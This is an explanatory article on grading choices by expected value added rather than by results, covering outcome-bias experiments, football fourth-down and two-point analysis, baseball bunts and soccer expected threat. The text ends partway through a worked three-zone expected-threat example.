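# Grading decisions by expected value added, from sports analytics to AI agents

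## Separating the quality of a decision from its result

Grading by expected value added means scoring a choice made under uncertainty by what it was worth at the time, not by how it turned out. The evaluator (a person, a formula or a computer model) estimates how good the situation was before the choice and how good a prospect the choice offered. The grade is the second estimate minus the first. Analysts of baseball and American football built the first versions in the 1960s and early 1970s. Soccer, chess and poker now have their own versions, and developers of AI agents (programs that work through a task in many steps) score those steps in much the same way.

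Suppose a man can choose his prize for visiting a holiday property. He can take $200 for certain, or spin a fair roulette wheel that pays $300 with a probability of 80% and otherwise nothing. The spin is worth 0.8 × $300 = $240 on average, so if he cares about average winnings, he should spin. If he spins and wins nothing, he still made the better choice, because the spin always had a one-in-five chance of paying nothing and he couldn't have predicted the result, however carefully he thought about it.

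### Outcome bias

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, put this case to 40 undergraduates and asked them to rate the quality of the man's thinking from −30 to 30. The average rating was 7.5 when he gambled and won, and −6.5 when he gambled and lost. The students knew the odds and knew that he had no relevant information they lacked. They could reasonably have preferred the sure $200, and on average they did rate that choice higher, but the result should not have affected their ratings because he chose before the wheel was spun. The result also affected ratings when he took the $200, which averaged 15.1 if he would have lost the gamble and 9.3 if he would have won.

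Outcome bias is the error of rating a decision higher or lower because of a result that nobody could have known at the time. Baron and Hershey found it in medicine too, in another of their five experiments. Twenty undergraduates judged a physician's decision to perform a bypass operation on a 55-year-old man with chest pain. The operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. On a scale from −3 to 3, students rated the decision 0.85 on average when the patient lived and −0.05 when he died. The researchers asked the last eight students whether results ought to count, and the seven who said no still showed the bias.

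Baron and Hershey acknowledge that results are sometimes relevant. If a judge does not know what the decision-maker knew, a disaster is some evidence that the decision was bad. People can also learn the odds from results when similar decisions recur. The experiments test whether judges count the result even when they already have all the information that the decision-maker had.

Their last experiment paired the better decision with the worse result. A fellow student bets on drawing a red card, first from a deck of unknown composition and then from an ordinary deck. If the first card is red, the unknown deck now seems to offer better than even odds, so the student who won should have stayed with it. A student who lost because the first card was black was right to switch. Of the 29 people who read about a winner, 13 became more willing to let that student choose for them and one became less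 willing. Of the 29 who read about a loser, three became more willing and 12 less.

The bypass result came from only twenty students, who each saw both versions of the case. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment online with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version. Ratings after success and after failure differed by 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations, more than in the original. Among participants who said results should not count, the gap was still 0.64, though with a wide margin of error (0.21 to 1.08).

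Professional basketball coaches also seem to judge decisions by their results, even though they have their own records at stake, unlike people answering a questionnaire. *Sticking with What (Barely) Worked* (Lefgren, Platt and Price, 2015) compared what coaches in the National Basketball Association (NBA) did after narrow losses and after narrow wins. A one-point margin is almost no evidence of which team is better. One-point winners and losers have nearly identical records over the five games before and the five after, as Price explains in Behavioral Scientist's *The Blame Game*. Yet across more than 20,000 games, coaches were 17% more likely to change their starting line-up after a close loss than after a close win.

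The economists also looked at opponents' free throws, unguarded shots whose success a coach can hardly influence. When opponents made 80% of them instead of 70%, the chance of a changed line-up in the following game rose by roughly half a percentage point. The effect is small, but it should be zero. Meier, Flepp and Franck (2023), in *Replication*, found the line-up pattern again in the NBA, as well as in women's professional basketball, college basketball and the National Football League (NFL). They add that the bias has weakened over time, though in the journal version they limit this claim to "some instances".

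Soccer allows an even closer comparison between success and failure. In *Fooled by Performance Randomness*, Gauriot and Page (2019) studied shots that hit the goal frame. According to their summary for The Conversation, 2,387 of these shots went in and 10,679 bounced away. They paired each scoring shot with a non-scoring one taken from within 45 centimetres of the same spot on the pitch, and found no visible difference in the players' skill or performance. Journalists nonetheless gave the scorers much higher match ratings, which one could defend because a goal matters to the match and a rating may be meant to reflect that. Coaches also gave the lucky scorers more playing time in the next match, which is harder to defend because neither past nor expected performance explained it.

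### The terms and their formulas

To avoid this bias, an evaluator needs to estimate what a choice was worth before its result was known. The estimate starts from a *state*, which is the situation at a given moment as described by the facts the evaluator's model uses. In American football, where a team has four attempts (called downs) to gain ten yards, a state might consist of the down, the yards still needed, the position on the field, the score and the time left. A *value model* assigns each state *s* a number, V(s), for how good it is.

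Two value models dominate football. *Win probability* is the estimated chance of winning from a given state. *Expected points* is the average net value of the next score. *nflWAR* (Yurko, Ventura and Horowitz, 2019) computes expected points by estimating the probability of each possible next scoring event in the half, multiplying it by the event's point value, and adding the products. A touchdown counts 7, a field goal 3 and a safety 2. These values are negative if the opponent scores, and the value is 0 if nobody does. Either model improves on counting yards, because gaining three yards is worth more when a team needs two than when it needs seven.

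No state has a value in itself. The chance of winning from here depends on how people will play from here, and the *baseline policy* is the way of playing that the value model assumes. A model fitted to league records assumes, roughly, average league play. Now suppose that someone in state *s* takes action *a*, and the next state turns out to be *s′*. Write Q(s, a) for the value of the action when chosen, meaning the average of V(s′) over all the next states that could follow, each weighted by its probability. The measures are then:

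| Measure | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Realised value added | V(s′) − V(s) | Value of the state after the action minus the value before it |
| Expected value added | Q(s, a) − V(s) | What the action promised when chosen, relative to the baseline policy |
| Luck | V(s′) − Q(s, a) | What happened, relative to what the action promised |
| Decision loss | max Q(s, b) − Q(s, a), over all available options *b* | How far the chosen option fell short of the best one |

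Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns from rewards, call expected value added the *advantage*.

Suppose a state is worth 0.60, meaning a 60% chance of winning under the baseline policy. A player picks an option worth 0.65, but the play goes badly and leaves a state worth 0.40. The realised value added is 0.40 − 0.60 = −0.20, which splits into +0.05 for the decision (0.65 − 0.60) and −0.25 for luck (0.40 − 0.65). An evaluator who looked only at the −0.20 would mark down a choice that beat the baseline. If another option was worth 0.70, the choice still beat the baseline but had a decision loss of 0.05, because it wasn't the best available. The "luck" term also includes how well the player carried out the choice and what the opponents did, which hardly matters for grading the decision but matters a great deal for grading the player.

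The familiar sports statistics do not separate the quality of a decision from its result. Win probability added and expected points added, as Yurko and colleagues define them, both subtract the value before a play from the value after it. They are therefore realised measures, which include the luck of each play. The word "expected" in "expected points added" refers to the points, but is easily misread as referring to the decision.

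The quality of a decision and its result can differ widely, as a notorious football play shows. In the Super Bowl of February 2015, Seattle trailed New England by four points with 26 seconds left, one yard from a winning touchdown. Seattle passed instead of running the ball, and New England's Malcolm Butler intercepted it. Grantland's *Super Bowl Wrap-up* reported that New England's win probability rose from 12% to 99%, according to the analyst Brian Burke's model, so Seattle's realised value added was −0.87.

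*In Partial Defense of the Seahawks' Play Calling*, a post from Princeton's technology-policy centre, CITP, gives rough odds of scoring for each choice. It assumes that a run scores 85% of the time, and that a second-down pass scores 50% of the time, falls incomplete 49% and is intercepted 1%. It also assumes that the clock allows only two plays if both are runs, but three if one is an incomplete pass, because that stops the clock. Running twice then scores 97.75% of the time. Passing first, then running up to twice if the pass is incomplete, scores 0.50 + 0.49 × 0.9775 = 97.90%. Running first and passing second scores 98.06%, even with worse odds for the later pass. On these numbers, the decision loss from passing first was 0.16 percentage points, while the play's result lowered Seattle's chances by 87 points.

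Those odds are guesses, and the answer depends on them. If Seattle had time for three runs, as some of the post's readers argued, running every time has a 1 − 0.15³ = 99.7% chance of scoring, and the decision loss grows to almost two percentage points. But NFL teams had scored on only 57.8% of runs from the one-yard line that season. With that figure and the post's other odds, passing first becomes the best of its three sequences. According to Grantland, the pass was wrong regardless, because New England was the league's worst team at stopping short-yardage runs and Seattle was one of the best at making them. Reasonable people can disagree about a decision loss of a few percentage points, but the interception should not change anyone's estimate of it much, since none of the 108 passes thrown from the one-yard line that season before this game had been intercepted.

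### Run expectancy and the sacrifice bunt

The oldest value models in sport are tables of averages. George Lindsey, a Canadian operations researcher, published one for baseball in 1963. It gave the average number of runs teams scored in the rest of the inning from each of the 24 combinations of outs and occupied bases, which analysts call *run expectancy*. In 1971 Virgil Carter, an NFL quarterback, and Robert Machol grouped football plays from similar situations and averaged the next points scored. People later used these averages in arguments over what to do on fourth down.

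In a sacrifice bunt in baseball, the batter taps the ball softly and accepts being out at first base so that a runner already on base can move up. In one such table, compiled by the analyst Tom Tango for the major-league seasons 2010 to 2015, a runner on first with nobody out is worth about 0.86 runs, and a runner on second with one out is worth about 0.66. A bunt that works as intended therefore has a realised value added of −0.20 runs.

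That is not yet a grade for the decision, because a bunt can go other ways. Suppose, for illustration, that it works as planned 80% of the time. Another 10% of the time the defence gets the lead runner, leaving a man on first with one out (0.51 runs), and 10% of the time everyone is safe, leaving men on first and second with nobody out (1.44 runs). Then

Q = 0.8 × 0.66 + 0.1 × 0.51 + 0.1 × 1.44 ≈ 0.72,

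and the expected value added is 0.72 − 0.86 = −0.14. The decision gets the same −0.14 whichever of the three things happens. Realised value added would be −0.20, −0.35 or +0.58, and a manager whose batter reached first safely would look like a genius.

The bunt can still be justified, depending on the batter and the unit of value. The 0.86 is an average over everyone who came to bat in that state, and for a very weak hitter the alternative to bunting is worth less than that. The expected value added against the league baseline is still −0.14, but the decision loss, which compares the bunt with what this batter could otherwise do, may be much smaller or even zero. The unit of value matters in the last inning of a tied game, when the home team needs only one run. In the same seasons, the chance of scoring at least once was roughly 42% before the bunt and 40% after a successful one, a far smaller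 drop than the one in expected runs.

### Adding up over a game

Realised value added has a convenient property, which is also its main weakness as a grade. Number the states of a game from s₀ at the start to s_T at the end, and add up the changes:

[V(s₁) − V(s₀)] + [V(s₂) − V(s₁)] + … + [V(s_T) − V(s_{T−1})] = V(s_T) − V(s₀).

Each intermediate value is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. If V is win probability, the final value is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, so the total is the result minus the starting value. (When the unit is runs, the sum also includes the runs scored on each play.) In Seattle's Super Bowl loss, for example, the team started at 0.50. The plays before the interception added a total of 0.38, the interception subtracted 0.87, and the remaining seconds subtracted 0.01. These changes sum to −0.50, which equals the final value of 0 minus the starting value of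 0.50.

If every game starts at 0.50, a team's win probability added over a season is half its wins minus half its losses. The statistic divides credit for results among plays, but the team's total contains no more information than the standings. The identity also holds for any value model that gets the final state right, even if its other estimates are badly wrong.

Expected value added, by contrast, leaves out the luck terms. Each luck term averages zero because Q is defined as the average of the next state's value. The sum of a long series of expected grades therefore reflects choices, and its exact value depends on the baseline.

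Grades that measure an agent against its own average play can show which of its choices were better than usual, but they cannot be used to rank agents. Suppose that in some state an agent takes an option worth 0.70 half the time and one worth 0.50 the other half. The state is worth 0.60 under the agent's own policy, so the two choices score +0.10 and −0.10. A much weaker agent that chooses equally between options worth 0.40 and 0.20 has a state value of 0.30 and gets the same two scores. Every agent graded this way averages zero, because V(s) is the average of Q(s, a) over the agent's own choices.

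To rank two agents, we need to measure both against the same baseline policy. Let V be the value under that policy, and suppose one agent plays many games from the same starting state s₀. By the identity above, its total realised value added per game averages out to its success rate minus V(s₀). The luck terms average zero, so its total expected value added has the same average. Since V(s₀) is the baseline's success rate, the agent's total expected value added per game, averaged over many games, equals its success rate minus the baseline's. Reinforcement-learning researchers call this the performance difference lemma.

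For example, a baseline might succeed half the time on a two-step task. The agent's first choice is worth 0.60, so its grade is +0.10. That choice leads with equal chance to a state worth 0.70 or one worth 0.50. In either state, the agent's second and last choice is worth 0.05 more than the baseline's, so its grade is +0.05. The agent's success rate is the average of 0.75 and 0.55, which is 0.65. This is 0.15 above the baseline, the same as the sum of the two grades.

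Yurko and colleagues faced the same problem when comparing football players. They left team strength out of their win probability model, so every game starts at 50% for both sides. Had they included it, players on good teams would have started from a higher win probability and earned less credit for the same plays, and players on bad teams would have earned more.

If the common baseline is average play, an average player who starts every week scores zero, the same as a player who never plays, although a team would much rather have the starter. Yurko and colleagues therefore measure players against replacement level, the standard of a player whom a team could readily sign.

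## Fourth downs and two-point tries in American football

The best-known use of value models in football is to grade coaches' fourth-down decisions. A team that has failed to gain ten yards in three attempts has one attempt left, and its coach has three options. The team can *go for it*, which means running an ordinary play to gain the remaining yards. If that works, the team gets four new downs, and if it fails, the opponent takes over where the play ended. The team can try a *field goal*, a kick between the posts at the far end, which scores three points and gets harder with distance. Or it can *punt*, kicking the ball far downfield so that the opponent takes over a long way from scoring.

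### The value of each option

*Analytics, have some humility* (Brill, Yurko and Wyner, 2025) sets out the standard calculation. Each fourth-down option can lead to a few possible next states, and its value is the average of the team's win probabilities in those states, weighted by how likely each state is. The calculation needs only one value model, which estimates W, the chance of winning for a team that has the ball on first down, because nearly every fourth-down play ends with one of the teams in that position. If the opponent has the ball, the deciding team's chance of winning is 1 − W.

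| Option | Win probability |
|---|---|
| Go for it | P(success) × W(own ball, further forward) + P(failure) × [1 − W(opponent's ball, where the play ended)] |
| Field goal | P(good) × [1 − W(opponent's ball after a kickoff, with the three points added)] + P(miss) × [1 − W(opponent's ball, at the spot of the kick)] |
| Punt | 1 − W(opponent's ball, where such a punt ends on average) |

The chances of success are estimated from past plays. To estimate the chance of gaining the yards needed, Brill and colleagues use the distance and the betting odds, which show how strong the offence is compared with the defence. For kicks, they use field position and the kicker's or punter's record.

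Take a play from the 2023 season, when the New England Patriots trailed the Indianapolis Colts by four points in the third quarter. New England needed three yards and was 17 yards from the end zone, the area a team must reach for a touchdown. Brill and colleagues put the chance of gaining the three yards at 48%. New England's win probability would be 49.9% after a success and 32.5% after a failure, so going for it was worth

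0.48 × 49.9% + 0.52 × 32.5% ≈ 40.8%.

A field goal from there succeeds about 90% of the time. But a successful kick would still leave New England a point behind, with a win probability of 40.6%, and a miss would leave it with 32.0%. Kicking therefore gave New England an expected win probability of 0.90 × 40.6% + 0.10 × 32.0% ≈ 39.7%, and punting gave it 32.0%. Going for it was 1.1 percentage points better than kicking, and would have remained better at any chance of success above about 41%. Coaches in this situation nonetheless kick about 85% of the time.

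The 1.1 points are the estimated decision loss from kicking. If New England had gone for it, its win probability would have risen by nine points or fallen by eight, depending on the result, so a grade based on the result would have mostly reflected luck.

### From expected points to win probability

Earlier analysts did the same averaging with a different value model. Brill and colleagues cite David Romer's 2006 study *Do Firms Maximize?* and Brian Burke's 2009 work, which both recommended the option with the most expected points. Teams went for it on fourth down so rarely that Romer used third downs to estimate how often they would succeed.

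Maximizing expected points doesn't always maximize a team's chance of winning, because the same three points can matter a lot or not at all. A team that trails by four with a minute left can add almost three expected points by kicking a short field goal, but it will almost certainly lose. Going for it adds fewer expected points if success is unlikely, but it is the only sensible choice. Ben Baldwin's public model of 2021 and the one Burke now runs with the broadcaster ESPN therefore recommend the option with the highest win probability. Whether they used expected points or win probability, these analysts concluded that NFL coaches kick too often.

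Win probability is the right objective, but it is harder to estimate than expected points. A typical game has several scores, so it provides several results for fitting an expected-points model but only one for fitting a win probability model.

### Many plays, few results

Brill and colleagues used 229,635 first-down plays from the 2006 to 2021 seasons and recorded for each whether the team with the ball went on to win. The sample contains less evidence than its size suggests, because the plays come from only 4,101 games, or about 56 per game, and every play in a game depends on the same final result. If a last-second kick that would have won the game hits the post, every entry for that game changes. Similarly, a lucky comeback adds many plays in which a team far behind went on to win, but together they are only one piece of evidence.

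Measuring how much this matters requires a game in which the true win probability is known. The same three researchers invented one, called "random walk football", in *Exploring the difficulty of estimating win probability* (Brill, Yurko and Wyner, 2025). The ball moves one step left or right on each play with equal probability. Reaching either end scores a point for one of the teams and sends the ball back to the middle. The game lasts 56 plays, and a coin flip settles a tie. The researchers could calculate the exact win probability of every state by working backwards from the last play, and check how close a fitted model came.

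Brill and colleagues generated 4,101 such games and fitted the kind of machine-learning model that football analysts use. It was only as accurate as a model fitted to 56% as many plays, each with its own independent result. By this measure, called the *effective sample size*, 16 seasons of data contain about as much information as eight or nine seasons of independent plays. With half as many games, the figure fell to 31%. This is a problem for analysts, who have good reason to prefer recent seasons because the game changes. Real football has far more possible states than the toy version, so they expect its effective sample size to be smaller still.

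### Refitting the model on resampled histories

Brill and colleagues used *bootstrapping* to test how much a fourth-down recommendation depends on the particular games in the record. They drew games at random from the 4,101 with replacement, so some games appeared several times and others never did. Within each game, they resampled the drives (a drive is one team's unbroken spell with the ball) in the same way. They built 101 such datasets, refitted the whole fourth-down model to each, and counted how many of the 101 models ranked the same option first. With 101 models, an answer takes about 15 seconds, which is fast enough to have it before the play begins.

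Brill and colleagues had to resample whole games because redrawing single plays would treat the plays as independent and make the estimates look too precise. When they redrew single plays in the toy game, intervals meant to contain the true win probability 90% of the time did so only 60% of the time. Redrawing games, and then plays within them, raised this to 76%. They reached 90% only by drawing about a third as many games for each history, which makes the refitted models vary more. The intervals then averaged 6.3 percentage points wide. Brill and colleagues recommend a similar adjustment for real data, but nobody can check whether those intervals are wide enough because the true win probabilities are unknown.

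For the Patriots' decision, Baldwin's public model gave going for it a 3.6-point edge over the field goal, which it rated a strong recommendation. In the model of Brill and colleagues, the edge was 1.1 points, with a 90% interval from −4 to +5. Going for it came first in 56% of the refitted models and the field goal in 44%. In the researchers' tests on games left out of the fitting, their model was also more accurate than Baldwin's, with a prediction error of 0.440 against 0.476. Calling every game a coin flip gave an error of 0.693. The data therefore do not show which choice was better, so they cannot show that a coach who kicked there made a mistake.

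A large edge can be less certain than a small one. In a 2022 game between the Chicago Bears and the New York Jets, a field goal was 4.2 points better for Chicago than going for it, but going for it was better in 40% of the refitted models. Earlier that season, when the Baltimore Ravens played the Jets, a punt was only 1.3 points better, but its interval ran from 0 to 3 and the punt was also better in most of the refitted models.

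### Grading coaches only where the answer is clear

Brill and colleagues then applied the method to every fourth down from 2018 to 2022. They called a recommendation confident if at least 83% of the refitted models agreed with it, and uncertain if fewer than 67% did. By this standard, 48% of the recommendations were confident and 27% were uncertain. Most decisions were close. The best option was ahead by less than one point in 44% of them and by less than four points in 87%.

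With the doubtful plays excluded, coaches made the right choice 91% of the time when they should have kicked, but only 49% of the time when they should have gone for it. This supports analysts' old complaint that coaches kick too often.

In December 2022, for example, the Las Vegas Raiders punted against the Los Angeles Rams when going for it was 2.9 points better, with an interval from 0 to 5. The Rams then drove 98 yards to win, but that result does not affect the punt's grade.

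Brill and colleagues conclude from these results that evaluators should not mark a coach down for a choice on an uncertain play, however large the estimated edge, because the edge may be noise. They would grade coaches only on the confident plays, and perhaps also on those where the models lean one way. Their own ranking uses the share of confident plays on which a coach chose the better option. John Harbaugh, whose Ravens were known for using analytics, is near the top, but so are Ron Rivera and Pat Shurmur, who had a more traditional reputation.

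This is a sensible rule for assigning blame, but the ranking counts every mistake equally, so a choice that lost half a point lowers a coach's ranking as much as one that lost six. Adding up the decision losses on confident plays would fix that. Brill and colleagues also think that analysts should make no recommendation on uncertain plays, which seems too strict. The coach still has to choose, and the option with the higher estimate is the better guess, if only slightly.

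### What the model leaves out

Resampling shows how much the estimates might change with a different set of games, but not whether the model has left out something important. Brill and colleagues name two omissions that matter on short fourth downs, one of which is the exact distance to go. The public data give the distance in whole yards, so a team that needs a few inches can look the same as a team that needs a full yard. Brill and colleagues cite the statistician Michael Lopez, who found that a finer measurement can change the forecast substantially.

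The model also leaves out the play that the coach has in mind. The Philadelphia Eagles' "tush push", in which teammates shove the quarterback forward from behind, gained a yard far more often than the league's average play, so the average chance of success on fourth-and-one was too low for the Eagles. A coach with an injured line and no good play might have equally good reasons to kick. When a coach departs from the recommendation, an evaluator can't always tell whether the coach made a mistake or knew something that the model left out. But private knowledge doesn't explain the 49% very convincingly, because it should sometimes favour going for it and sometimes favour kicking.

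The win probabilities also depend on the baseline policy, because they come from seasons in which teams usually punted. If every team goes for it more often, having the ball becomes worth more in many game situations, and a model fitted to the old seasons will gradually go out of date. Brill and colleagues note that the success rate has so far not fallen as teams have gone for it more often.

### Trailing by eight

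Fans and analysts also argue about what a team should do after a touchdown, which is worth six points. The scoring team can kick for one extra point, which nearly always works, or run a single play from two yards out for two points, which works about half the time. Suppose a team trailing by 14 late in the game scores a touchdown and is now eight behind. Most coaches used to kick in this situation, but analysts recommend trying for two.

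Their argument assumes that the team will score another touchdown, that the opponent won't score again, that kicks always succeed, and that overtime is a coin flip. A team that kicks after both touchdowns ties the game and wins 50% of the time. Now let *p* be the chance that a two-point try succeeds. If the team tries for two after the first touchdown and succeeds, it trails by six, and the next touchdown and kick win the game by one point. If the try fails, the team can try again after the second touchdown and reach overtime that way. Its chance of winning is

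p + (1 − p) × p × ½.

With *p* = 0.5, this is 0.5 + 0.125 = 62.5%. Trying for two is better than kicking when the formula gives more than 50%. The two choices are equal when *p*² − 3*p* + 1 = 0, so the break-even rate is (3 − √5)/2, or about 38.2%.

The early try helps because the team learns sooner how many points it needs after the second touchdown. If it kicked first and tried for two only after the second touchdown, it would also win 50% of the time, since it would have no chance to make up for a failure. The whole 12.5-percentage-point advantage comes from games in which the first try fails and the second succeeds.

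*Going for 2 down 8 points*, an ESPN explainer (Walder, 2019), replaces the round numbers with league averages of 94% for kicks and 48% for two-point tries. At these rates, a team wins 59% of the time if it tries for two first and 45.5% if it kicks twice. The advantage grows because a team that kicks twice has to make both kicks, which also lowers the break-even rate for two-point tries to about 35%.

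### Recht's objections

The computer scientist Ben Recht has been arguing against this strategy for years. *Go for Two to Know Exactly What You Need* (Recht, 2026) compares the results of the two choices since the start of the 2025 season. Teams that tried for two when trailing by eight won two games and lost 11. Teams that kicked won two, lost eight and tied one. Recht agrees that these samples are far too small to show that either choice is better. His objection is that analysts should have results to support them before they call a coach's choice obviously wrong.

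Recht also looked at the part of the calculation that produces the advantage. Of the 45 teams that had tried for two in this situation since 2015, 22 failed. According to the calculation, some of those 22 should have scored again, made the second try and gone to overtime, but none did.

That is weaker evidence than it sounds, because 19 of the 22 never scored another touchdown, and the calculation concerns only teams that do. A team that kicks also loses if it doesn't score again. In the other three games, the Jets made their second try and tied the Detroit Lions, but the Lions scored again in the last four and a half minutes and won. The Cleveland Browns missed their second try and lost. The Atlanta Falcons also missed theirs, but got the ball back and beat the Tampa Bay Buccaneers by a point with a field goal. One success in three tries is about what a coin flip would give, so these games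 are hardly evidence against the assumed success rate.

Two of the three do support another of Recht's points, that football is more complicated than the calculation. The calculation leaves out late scores by the opponent and third chances to score, like Atlanta's. The Eagles also won with a third chance on Thanksgiving in 2026, according to Dawg Pound Daily's *Todd Monken's take on going for 2 down 14* (2026). They cut a 14-point deficit against the Dallas Cowboys to eight with more than ten minutes left, missed both two-point tries, and still won on a field goal with two seconds left.

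Win–loss records could not show which choice is better, even over many seasons. Suppose that one team in five goes on to score the touchdown it needs without conceding any more points. Trying for two would then win 12.5% of all such games and kicking 10%. A researcher would need about 2,500 games with each choice to have an 80% chance of detecting so small a difference. Recht counted 24 games in total over roughly a season and a half. He is right that the results don't show an advantage, but they would look much the same if the analysts were right.

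### Which assumptions carry the result

The calculation is only as reliable as its assumptions. For each one, the table gives the value at which kicking becomes just as good, with the others held at their simple values.

| Assumption | Simple value | Kicking is equally good at |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate of both two-point tries | 50% | 38.2% |
| Success rate of the second try, after a failed first one | 50% | 0% |
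| Chance of winning in overtime | 50% | 66.7% |
| Chance of another touchdown after kicking, compared with after trying for two | the same | one-quarter higher |
| Chance of holding a one-point lead, compared with holding a tie | the same | one-quarter lower |

The success rate is the most obvious thing to check. Teams made 48.7% of their two-point tries from 2010 to 2023, but only 32.4% in the first half of the 2024 season, TribLive reported. At 32.4%, the simple formula gives 43.4%, and kicking is clearly better. But in 2023 teams made 55.1%, according to Fox Sports, which also found wide differences between teams. Half a season contains too few tries to outweigh 14 years, so about 50% is still the best guess for an average team. A coach with a weak offence facing a strong defence could reasonably guess lower. Walder used 40% as a pessimistic case, and going for two still came out ahead.

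The chance of winning in overtime matters less, because a team would have to expect to win two-thirds of its overtimes for kicking to be as good, and few teams that were just 14 points behind can expect that.

The most common objection from fans and former players is that kicking makes another touchdown more likely. Dawg Pound Daily, a Cleveland fan site, argues that trailing by seven after a kick builds momentum and puts pressure on the opponent, whereas a failed two-point try hurts the team's confidence. This might be partly true, but kicking would have to raise the chance of another touchdown by a quarter, for example from 20% to 25%, to cancel the advantage of going for two. The site doesn't measure the effect. Any measurement would also have to include the half of tries that succeed, which leave the team only six behind and presumably lift its spirits.

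The last row of the table seems to me the more serious worry about the calculation. A team that takes a one-point lead with two minutes left can still lose, because the opponent now has to score and will go for it on fourth down where it might have punted in a tied game. TribLive mentions a 2019 game in which the Denver Broncos took the lead with a late two-point try, but Chicago then converted a fourth down and won with a field goal. If the opponent is equally likely to score in either case, both strategies lose the same proportion of their value and trying for two is still better. It becomes worse only if a lead is much harder to hold than a tie. For example, if a team could hold a tie 80% of the time, trying for two would be worse only if the team held a one-point lead less than 60% of the time. The danger is small when the second touchdown comes in the last seconds, and grows with the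 time left.

A full win probability model is a useful check because it includes late scores and extra possessions. Trying for two also comes out ahead in ESPN's model, Walder reports, and in a FiveThirtyEight chart for most of the game. These models have the same uncertainty that Brill and colleagues found on fourth downs, where edges of two or three points were often doubtful, but their results are consistent with a calculation that doesn't depend on them. Trying for two is probably the better choice for an average team late in the game, but the advantage over the whole game is only a few percentage points, so Walder's description of it as a "slam-dunk decision" is too strong.

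### What coaches do now

Coaches now follow the analysts' advice much more closely than they used to. By 2019, teams were going for it on fourth-and-one and fourth-and-two more often than in any season of the previous two decades, according to the NFL's *When are teams being more aggressive on fourth down?* (2019). Newsday (2026) reported that the 2025 season set a record for the fewest punts per game. In the first weekend of the playoffs that followed, teams went for it 29 times and succeeded 15 times, and Chicago won its game without punting.

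Aggressive fourth-down decisions don't all come from studying the models. Dan Campbell of the Detroit Lions was one of the two most aggressive coaches on fourth down in the 2026 season (Smith, 2026, *Lions vs. Patriots matches up this year's two most aggressive head coaches*), and he has said that these choices rest on belief, not on any detailed study (Smith, 2026, *Dan Campbell*). That October, the Lions went for it on fourth-and-one deep in their own half, in a tied game with 4:53 left, and lost two yards. Quarterback Jared Goff defended the decision afterwards (Williams, 2026, *Jared Goff backs Dan Campbell's decision to go for it*).

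Two-point tries have changed even faster. Walder found that from 2000 to 2017, only two teams deliberately tried for two after cutting a 14-point deficit to eight, and one of them was playing in a snowstorm. In November 2026, TSN's *The math behind why some teams go for 2 when down 8* called the decision "far more common", though it still puzzled some broadcasters and fans. Recht counts 13 tries and 11 kicks in that situation since the start of 2025, so Dawg Pound Daily overstates the change when it calls the try almost automatic. The 33rd Team explains the strategy with a game in which the Green Bay Packers trailed the New Orleans Saints by 14 with seven minutes left, made the two-point try after their first touchdown, and won 18–17 with a second touchdown and a kick.

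People were still arguing about the strategy in December 2026. In Defector's *A Spicy Argument About The Down-Eight Test* (2026), the columnist Drew Magary called the logic sound but disliked the strategy because he had "seen too many teams blow these initial conversion attempts". About half of those first attempts should fail, and the 62.5% figure already includes those failures.

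## Valuing every pass and shot in soccer

Fourth downs are unusually easy to grade because play stops, the coach chooses among three options, and the next state is clear within seconds. In soccer, play rarely stops, 22 players act at once, and a match produces only two or three goals on average. *Valuing On-the-Ball Actions in Soccer* (Van Roy, Robberechts and colleagues, 2020) reports that shots and assists make up less than 1% of all actions on the ball, so an evaluator who counted only those would leave almost all actions ungraded.

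Soccer analysts usually value a game state by the chance of a goal soon, not by the chance of winning. Most of them work from event data, which record the time, place, type and result of each action on the ball. Tracking data also show where the players away from the ball are, but they cost more, and leagues usually don't share them.

*A Multiresolution Stochastic Process Model for Predicting Basketball Possession Outcomes* (Cervone, D'Amour and colleagues, 2014) introduced a similar model for basketball. It uses tracking data to estimate, moment by moment, how many points a possession will bring on average. In one Miami Heat possession, the estimate rose from about 1 point to 1.34 as a player drove to the basket, then fell to 0.77 when he dribbled past it without shooting.

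### Expected goals

*Expected goals*, or xG, is the estimated probability that a shot will score. Analysts fit a model to thousands of past shots, each marked as a goal or a miss, using inputs such as the distance to the goal, the angle between the posts as the shooter sees them, and whether the player used foot or head. *Rethinking player evaluation in sports* (Bajons and Kook, 2025) traces an early version to 1997. Recent versions also use the positions of the defenders and the goalkeeper.

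A shot with an xG of 0.10 counts as 0.10 goals whether or not it goes in, which removes the luck of the finish. But xG alone isn't enough to grade the decision to shoot, because the quality of that decision also depends on what the team could have done by keeping the ball. The evaluator also needs a value for having the ball at any point on the pitch.

### Expected threat on a pitch of three zones

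*Expected threat*, or xT, provides such a value. The analyst Karun Singh proposed the name in a 2018 blog post, according to Soccermatics' *Expected Threat*, a lesson in an online course. The method divides the pitch into zones and gives each zone *z* the probability that a team with the ball there will score before losing it:

xT(z) = s(z) × xG(z) + m(z) × Σ T(z→z′) × xT(z′).

Here s(z) is the chance that the player's next action is a shot, xG(z) is the chance that a shot from zone z scores, and m(z) is the chance that the player instead moves the ball by passing or dribbling. T(z→z′) is the chance that such a move takes the ball to zone z′ with the team still in possession, and the sum runs over all zones z′. The T values for a zone add up to less than 1 because some moves lose the ball, which the formula counts as zero.

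The zone values appear on both sides of the equation, so analysts solve it in rounds. Take a pitch with only three zones and these invented numbers:

| Zone | Shoots | Shot scores | Move ends in own half | Move ends in attacking half | Move ends in penalty area | Move loses the ball |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own half | 0% | – | 50% | 30% | 0% | 20% |
| Attacking half, outside the penalty area | 10% | 5% | 20% | 40% | 10% | 30% |
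| Penalty area | 40% | 15% | 0% | 30% | 20% | 50% |

Every value starts at zero. In the first round, only immediate shots count, so the penalty area gets 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.060 and the attacking half gets 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005. In the second round, the attacking half gets

0.005 + 0.9 × (0.2 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.005 + 0.1 × 0.060) ≈ 0.012.

Each further round looks one action further ahead, until the values stop changing.

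| Round | Own half | Attacking half | Penalty area |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.005 | 0.060 |
| 2 | 0.002 | 0.012 | 0.068 |
| 3 | 0.004 | 0.016 | 0.070 |
| Final | 0.013 | 0.022 | 0.073 |

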